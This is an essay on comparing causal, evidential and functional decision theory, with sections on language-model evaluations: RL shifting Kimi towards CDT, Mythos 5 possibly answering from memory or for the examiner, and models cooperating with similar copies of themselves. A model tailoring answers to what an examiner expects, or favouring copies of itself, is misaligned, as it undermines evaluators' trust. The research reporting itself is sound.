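Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it gave FDT's answer 10 times. Nobody has labelled the questions with FDT's verdicts, so these figures rely on the model's own account of FDT. Still, they suggest that the trend towards EDT may really be a trend towards FDT.

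Some attitude questions also measure something other than a preference between CDT and EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could easily think no warning is necessary.

### What an attitude score says about a theory

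If models that understand decision theory better also prefer one-boxing, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among independent judges would be, because companies train the models on much of the same text. Human experts also lean towards two-boxing, which specialists in decision theory favour more than most groups do.

An experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6 shows that training can change the score without improving the arguments. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training the model on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

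The training compared the model's answers in groups of 16 and graded each by how it would do against the other 15. If eight cooperate, a cooperator averages −0.07 and a defector averages 1.07. Training therefore made defection more common, although 16 cooperators would each average 1 and 16 defectors 0. Like the learner that ends up two-boxing, the model received rewards that compared its actions while holding everyone else's behaviour constant.

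The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The training was kept simple so that an effect would be easy to find, and companies are unlikely to train models on exactly this game. But the training gave Kimi no new reason to think CDT is correct, so a model's attitude score can reflect its rewards as much as its understanding.

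### Answers from memory

The most famous problems are poor tests of a language model's reasoning because the model has probably read about them. In one transcript in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 calculates what each theory recommends in XOR blackmail, but it also recognises the problem from the FDT paper, recalls that Yudkowsky and Soares favour refusing to pay, and writes "The expected answer: No." Its answer could come from the calculation, from memory, or from a guess about what the examiner wants. Before its training, Kimi similarly noted that puzzles about copies are often designed to encourage cooperation.

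Changing a problem's numbers can help to separate reasoning from memory. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* described an informal test of seven models, all of which one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. The next question was whether their answer would change if box B could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, the values under EDT and FDT are

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

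two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

CDT recommends two-boxing as always, so all three theories now agree. Only two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated roughly the same two values as DeepSeek but still chose one box.

This doesn't prove that the other models were reciting an answer, because the questions didn't state the predictor's accuracy, and one-boxing still wins by $1 against a perfect predictor. Claude assumed a reliable predictor and compared $1,001 with $1,000. A better test would state the accuracy and ask each question many times. But given the figures Grok had calculated, its answer is hard to defend under any of the three theories, and the original problem wouldn't have revealed this.

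The models that answered a question about the smoking lesion all chose to smoke. Smoking, together with one-boxing, is the pattern FDT recommends. EDT also recommends it if the tickle defence works, and a model could pick it up from reading defences of FDT.

### Cooperation between similar models

Having models play a game avoids some of the problems with asking for their opinions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026). In some trials, they told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

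Six of the nine models moved from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but this fell to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

In their written reasoning, the models interpreted "similar" in different ways. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they also had to assume what it would do otherwise. If the other player defects whenever it doesn't match, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, where b is the similarity score as a fraction, so EDT recommends cooperating above 50%. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't match, the threshold is 75%, as with the imperfect twin. So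 at 60%, two models could both follow EDT and make different choices. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, as a CDT agent would.

Wording still affected cooperation after Kundu and colleagues rewrote the prompt to make "similar" clearer. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

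Five of the models also played with scores that supposedly came from particular tests, including random coin tosses and die rolls. Agreement between coin tosses is no evidence about how another player will choose, so it shouldn't affect an agent following CDT, EDT or FDT. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A model that cooperates because of a high score may therefore be responding to the word "similar" rather than applying EDT or FDT.

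The models' payoffs also depended on where the similarity score came from. Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from how often the models gave the same answers. The average payoff was 1.73 with scores from a test of moral choices, but only 1.02 with scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, where the models' answers differed so much that they almost always defected. When the models instead judged their similarity on that exam by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they considered themselves much more alike, and the average rose to 1.62.

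## Weighting the problems, with a worked comparison

In the tournament between programs, PrudentBot came first until KindBots made up more than a fifth of the field, and then FairBot overtook it. Comparisons of decision theories have the same weakness. For almost any two theories, as Weatherson points out, someone can construct a problem where one does better on average than the other. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much each problem counts, unless one theory does at least as well as its rivals on every problem in the set. A theory's overall score is

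w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is its score in problem 1, w₁ is the weight of that problem, and the weights add up to 1.

The simplest proposal is to weight every fair problem equally. No-free-lunch theorems might seem to show that all theories would then tie.

### What a no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem is about search. A program looks for the lowest value of a function by checking one point after another. There are finitely many points and possible values, the program never checks a point twice, and it knows nothing about the function except the values it has already found. Its score depends only on those values. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact statement. For any two programs a and b, any number of steps and any score k,

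number of functions on which a scores k = number of functions on which b scores k

where each side counts every possible function. If all functions are equally likely, every program has the same average score. For example, suppose there may or may not be a prize behind each of two doors, and a program can open one door. There are four possible arrangements. A program that always opens the left door finds a prize in two of them, and so does one that always opens the right door.

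The result depends on the equal weights. Igel and Toussaint explain that programs tie over a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its points always gives another function in the set. They also prove that when functions can have unequal probabilities, all programs tie if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this condition "block uniformity".

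Few sets of problems meet these conditions. Four points with two possible values each give 16 functions, which form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of those are closed under permutation. Even a mild assumption about the world, such as that neighbouring points never differ by the largest possible amount, can break the condition.

Wolpert has defended the equal weights by arguing that as many ways of weighting the possible situations favour program A over program B as favour B over A, according to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). But this argument again assumes equal weights, this time over the weightings themselves, and the paper replies that one can demand a reason for adopting any weighting at all. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of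 structure. A random string of bits has at most a 2¹⁻ᵏ chance of having a description k bits shorter than itself, which is about one in a million for 21 bits. Ordinary text and pictures compress by far more than that, so the strings we encounter are not drawn from a world where all strings are equally likely.

### Counting every fair problem equally

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives a close counterpart in decision theory. An agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but in fact A pays nothing and B pays $10. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all choose A and get nothing. A "Bad Decision Theory" that always does the opposite of CDT gets $10. If the description were true half the time, every agent would average $5. They would tie because the description would carry no information about the payoffs, so the agents would have as little information as the search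 program.

In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and a theory can use them. Suppose a second version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who is wrong 99% of the time. Two-boxers usually find the million, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents all take both boxes and average $991,000. Across this version and the usual one, CDT agents average $501,000, while EDT and FDT agents average $990,500. The reversed problem doesn't cancel EDT and FDT's advantage in the original, because their agents change their choice when the predictor changes. No-free-lunch theorems therefore give no reason to expect the theories to tie over fair problems.

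Equal counting requires a list of fair problems, and nobody has one. There are infinitely many fair problems, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. A finite list depends on how finely its author divides the problems. XOR blackmail could count as one problem or as 2,000, with demands running from $1 to $2,000 in steps of a dollar. If 1% of houses have termites, CDT's leads over EDT in those 2,000 problems add up to $1,980,990, about twice EDT's lead of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. Dividing Newcomb's problem by the predictor's accuracy instead could put EDT ahead again.

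### Weighting by frequency

Wei Dai prefers to judge theories on the problems agents will actually face, which suggests weighting each problem by the share of decisions that take its form. Greene suggests something similar for agents with limited time and ability. The experimenter stipulates a set of problems, the agents' abilities and a time limit, and the better theories are those with the highest weighted average of success.

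Which theory wins then depends on what the world is like. MacAskill makes this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by asking which theory he would want his child to follow. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew the contents and she didn't. So the weights also depend on what the person setting them knows.

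Philosophers disagree about how often the theories conflict in real life. Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that such cases are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem description often deals with them without settling which theory is right. José Luis Bermúdez denies that EDT and CDT conflict in realistic cases. Gallow's review of the essay collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, links Bermúdez's reasoning to the tickle defence. Before choosing, a realistic agent can learn everything readily available about the prediction, not only about her own desires.

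In a familiar test case, voting costs someone $20 of effort, victory for her candidate is worth $10,000 to her, and her ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. Under CDT, her vote is worth one cent, so she stays at home. Under EDT, it also matters that her voting is evidence that people like her are voting too. If it makes her one percentage point more confident of victory, her vote is worth about $100, and she goes to the polls. On Bermúdez's view, she could first notice how keen she feels and read the turnout forecasts, and voting would then give her no new evidence. That is often true, though someone still wavering on election day may not know how other waverers will decide.

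FDT's recommendation on voting is harder to calculate, because it depends on how many other voters use a similar enough decision procedure. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says that even FDT's defenders admit they can't put a value on a vote. Another thinks people behave more as FDT recommends than as CDT or EDT recommends. The first replies that people vote because they enjoy taking part and like being seen to vote, which gives them an ordinary causal reason to do it. High turnout is therefore weak evidence about which theory people follow.

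Gallow's other example is a Calvinist who resists temptation because resisting is a sign that God has already chosen him for heaven. It is unclear which standard problem this adds weight to. If God chose people by foreseeing their conduct, it resembles Newcomb's problem. If divine grace produces both the good conduct and the salvation, it resembles the smoking lesion, and resisting only deprives the Calvinist of some pleasure. An EDT agent resists in both cases, but an FDT agent resists only in the first.

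According to Schwarz in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic. Schwarz thinks an experimenter could stage others. A participant takes a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes, and then sees a transparent box with $10 and an opaque one with $1,000 or nothing. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box is full only if she left the $10 then. The money goes to her favourite charity. She has watched other participants, but they could be paid actors, since she only has to believe the story. An EDT agent leaves the $10 if she thinks yesterday's choice has more than a 50.5% chance of matching today's. But a case that can be staged may still be rare.

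The strongest argument that CDT and FDT often disagree comes from trust. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives the example of employers, who hire people only if they expect them not to slack off or cause trouble. Hiring is common, but most jobs also give a CDT agent a causal reason to work, because an employer can dismiss someone or refuse a reference. The two theories disagree only about effort that nobody will ever check. MacAskill adds that a causal decision theorist can assess characters as well as acts, and may conclude that being someone who keeps promises has the best effects. Situations like the hitchhiker's are therefore much rarer than trust in general, and none of these writers estimates how much rarer.

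How often an agent faces a problem may also depend on its theory, because people have a reason to send more XOR letters to EDT agents and to offer more losing boxes to CDT agents. A comparison that gives each problem the same frequency for every agent omits the extra losses from being exploitable. To include them, a comparison would have to count the letters and offers each agent actually receives, starting before anyone decides whom to target.

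### Cancelling problems against their mirror images

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* tries to avoid relying on frequencies for the deceptive and rigged problems. In Newcomb's Revenge, one of the deceptive problems, a predictor called Omicron simulates what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Omicron gives the agent $1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes the extra $1,000, and the real agent can then take or leave another $1,000. The simulated agent believes it faces the ordinary problem, so an FDT agent's simulation leaves the $1,000 and she doesn't get the million. If the simulation knew the truth, it would take the $1,000 and she would end up with $1,001,000.

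Newcomb's Apology reverses the reward, paying $1,000,000 if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000. The post adds two rigged problems that simply pay the followers of one theory. All the predictors are perfect.

| Problem | Who gets the million | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Agents who will leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Revenge | Agents whose deceived simulation takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
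| Apology | Agents whose deceived simulation leaves the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rigged for CDT | CDT agents | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Rigged for FDT | FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The post treats Revenge and Apology as symmetrical, and the two rigged problems as well. Each pair then adds nothing to either theory's lead, so only Newcomb's problem is left and FDT wins. Writing N, R, A, C and F for the five weights, in the order of the table, FDT's overall lead is

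$999,000 × N + $1,000,000 × (A + F − R − C)

The bracket is zero when the problems that favour FDT have the same total weight as those that favour CDT. If the weights are 0.1 for Newcomb, 0.4 for Revenge, 0.2 for Apology and 0.15 for each rigged problem, CDT leads by $100,100.

Symmetry is a good reason to weight the problems equally when someone has no idea which is more common, but the real frequencies may differ. A trickster has a reason to design tricks that work on whichever kind of agent they mostly meet, CDT or FDT. If Newcomb's problem is very rare, as Briggs's view suggests, a very small imbalance between the deceptive problems is enough to put CDT ahead.

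The weights can also change what an agent does. The post's author describes a small Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a "Bloody Revenge" problem, with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion, that depends on what the agent would do in the small one. An FDT agent who might be in either simulation compares a $999 gain from one-boxing in the small problem with a gain of about $1 billion from two-boxing in the other. She two-boxes if she thinks Bloody Revenge is more than about a millionth as likely as the small problem. Scoring her on the small problem therefore requires saying which other problems are possible and how likely they are. Another commenter asks why an AI should trust its own estimate of those probabilities.

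Even if the deceptive and rigged problems cancel out, the fair ones still need weights, and symmetry doesn't determine how much XOR blackmail should count relative to Newcomb's problem.

### A worked comparison

The comparison below is an original calculation using payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares. As before, the 1% infestation rate is an added assumption.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
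| Newcomb, 99% accurate predictor | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| XOR blackmail, perfect predictor | −0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,000 | −0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = −$10,990 | −0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,000 |
| Hitchhiker, 99% accurate driver | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 |
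| Total | $11,000 | $989,010 | $1,969,010 |

With equal weights the order is FDT, EDT, CDT. To see how far this depends on the weights, let n, x and h be the weights of Newcomb, XOR blackmail and the hitchhiker. Then

EDT's lead over CDT = $979,000 × n − $990 × x

FDT's lead over CDT = $979,000 × n + $979,010 × h

FDT's lead over EDT = $990 × x + $979,010 × h

FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on every problem here, so no choice of weights can put it behind. EDT stays ahead of CDT unless XOR blackmail is at least about 989 times as common as Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker problem doesn't affect that comparison, because CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay.

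The infestation rate hardly matters either. If it is t, CDT's lead in XOR blackmail is (1 − t) × $1,000. That can't exceed $1,000, so XOR blackmail would always have to be at least 979 times as common as Newcomb's problem for CDT to match EDT. Changing the story matters far more. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where a trader faces a possible scandal, a policy of paying costs an extra $99.6 million on average. With that version in place of the termites, CDT comes out ahead of EDT unless Newcomb's problem is at least about 102 times as common as XOR blackmail. Both versions test the same feature of EDT, so the reversal comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of stakes.

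Rescaling removes the effect of the stakes. In each problem, the theory with the highest average gets 1, the theory with the lowest gets 0, and any other score keeps its relative distance between them:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

CDT scores 0 in Newcomb's problem and 1 in XOR blackmail, EDT scores the reverse, and FDT scores 1 in both. If the two problems have equal weight, CDT and EDT tie at an average of 0.5. Both score 0 in the hitchhiker problem, so adding it with equal weight leaves them tied at 1/3.

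The tie depends on what the 0 and 1 stand for. If they stand for the worst and best possible outcomes in each problem, instead of the worst and best averages, Newcomb's problem runs from $0 to $1,001,000 and XOR blackmail from −$1,000,000 to $0, since a perfect predictor never collects payment from someone with termites. EDT then averages about 0.989 over the two problems and CDT about 0.500. The $990 difference in XOR blackmail again has little effect on the scores, because it is small next to the cost of an infestation.

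Money weighted by frequency seems the better score for someone choosing a theory to live by, provided that the dollar figures measure how much she cares about each outcome. Rescaling by the theories' averages would be a strange way to make that choice, because it gives a difference of $990 the same importance as one of $979,000. It suits someone who treats each problem as a test of one feature and wants to know how many tests a theory passes.

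### Adding Bomb

In Bomb, CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay $100. FDT agents take Left, and with death again valued at −$1,000,000, they lose almost nothing on average, but an agent who has already seen the bomb loses the equivalent of the full $1,000,000.

The table gives every problem equal weight. Its dollar figures are totals, and its rescaled figures are averages, with the scale set by the theories' own highest and lowest scores.

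| Problems and scoring | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, dollars | $11,000 | $989,010 | $1,969,010 |
| Original three, rescaled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| With Bomb scored by policy, dollars | $10,900 | $988,910 | $1,969,010 |
| With Bomb scored by policy, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| With Bomb scored after seeing the bomb, dollars | $10,900 | $988,910 | $969,010 |
| With Bomb scored after seeing the bomb, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
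| All four scored after any observation, dollars | $10,900 | $1,988,900 | −$11,000 |
| All four scored after any observation, rescaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Scoring Bomb by policy changes almost nothing, but scoring it after the agent has seen the bomb puts EDT first by $19,900. FDT then stays ahead only if Bomb gets less than about 98% of the weight given to each other problem. Weighting by frequency easily meets that condition, because an FDT agent almost never sees a bomb. A critic like MacAskill has to justify the weight on other grounds, such as how bad FDT's advice seems.

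Like the earlier totals that included Bomb, those two rows mix standards. The last two rows apply one standard to every problem. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has $1,000,000 if she refuses to pay and $999,000 if she pays. Among people who have received the XOR letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Newcomb's problem keeps its usual averages because the player observes nothing about box B. In these two rows, EDT comes first and FDT last.

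A causalist would object to the treatment of the letter and compare people whose houses are in the same condition, which puts refusers $1,000 ahead. EDT would still lead in dollars, and FDT would still finish $21,900 behind CDT. That narrow gap between FDT and CDT would disappear if a slow death were valued as a loss of less than $978,100, but few people would set the figure that low.

FDT therefore ranks first under any weights if we judge policies, but it loses first place if we judge every choice after the observation. With these payoffs, EDT stays ahead of CDT in every dollar row, but the two tie in most of the rescaled rows. EDT and CDT get the same result on Bomb under either score because their followers do the same thing in it.

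### A checklist for reporting a comparison

This checklist is also an original proposal and not an established standard. The right-hand column fills it in for the comparison above.

| What to report | The worked comparison |
|---|---|
| Theories, including the version of each | CDT; EDT without Jeffrey's or Eells's refinements; FDT, assuming that the predictors and the driver respond to the agent's procedure |
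| Selection rule | Famous problems, chosen because they separate the theories, with the results already known |
| Specifications | 99% accuracy for Newcomb's predictor and the driver; a perfect letter-writer; 1% of houses infested; survival worth $1,000,000; no binding or randomising |
| Score | Average winnings of everyone who enters a problem, in dollars and rescaled; Bomb also scored after the agent sees the bomb |
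| Exclusions | Deceptive problems, problems rigged for one theory, and diagonal problems. Simulating an FDT agent to fill box B would cost FDT $1,000 against its rivals, so that problem would need about 980 times the weight of each of the original three to put EDT first |
| Weights | Equal, for lack of any measured frequencies |
| Range of weights over which the ranking holds | Policies, in dollars: FDT first or tied at any weights; EDT ahead of CDT while XOR blackmail has less than about 989 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. Policies, rescaled: EDT ahead of CDT only if Newcomb's problem has more weight than XOR blackmail |
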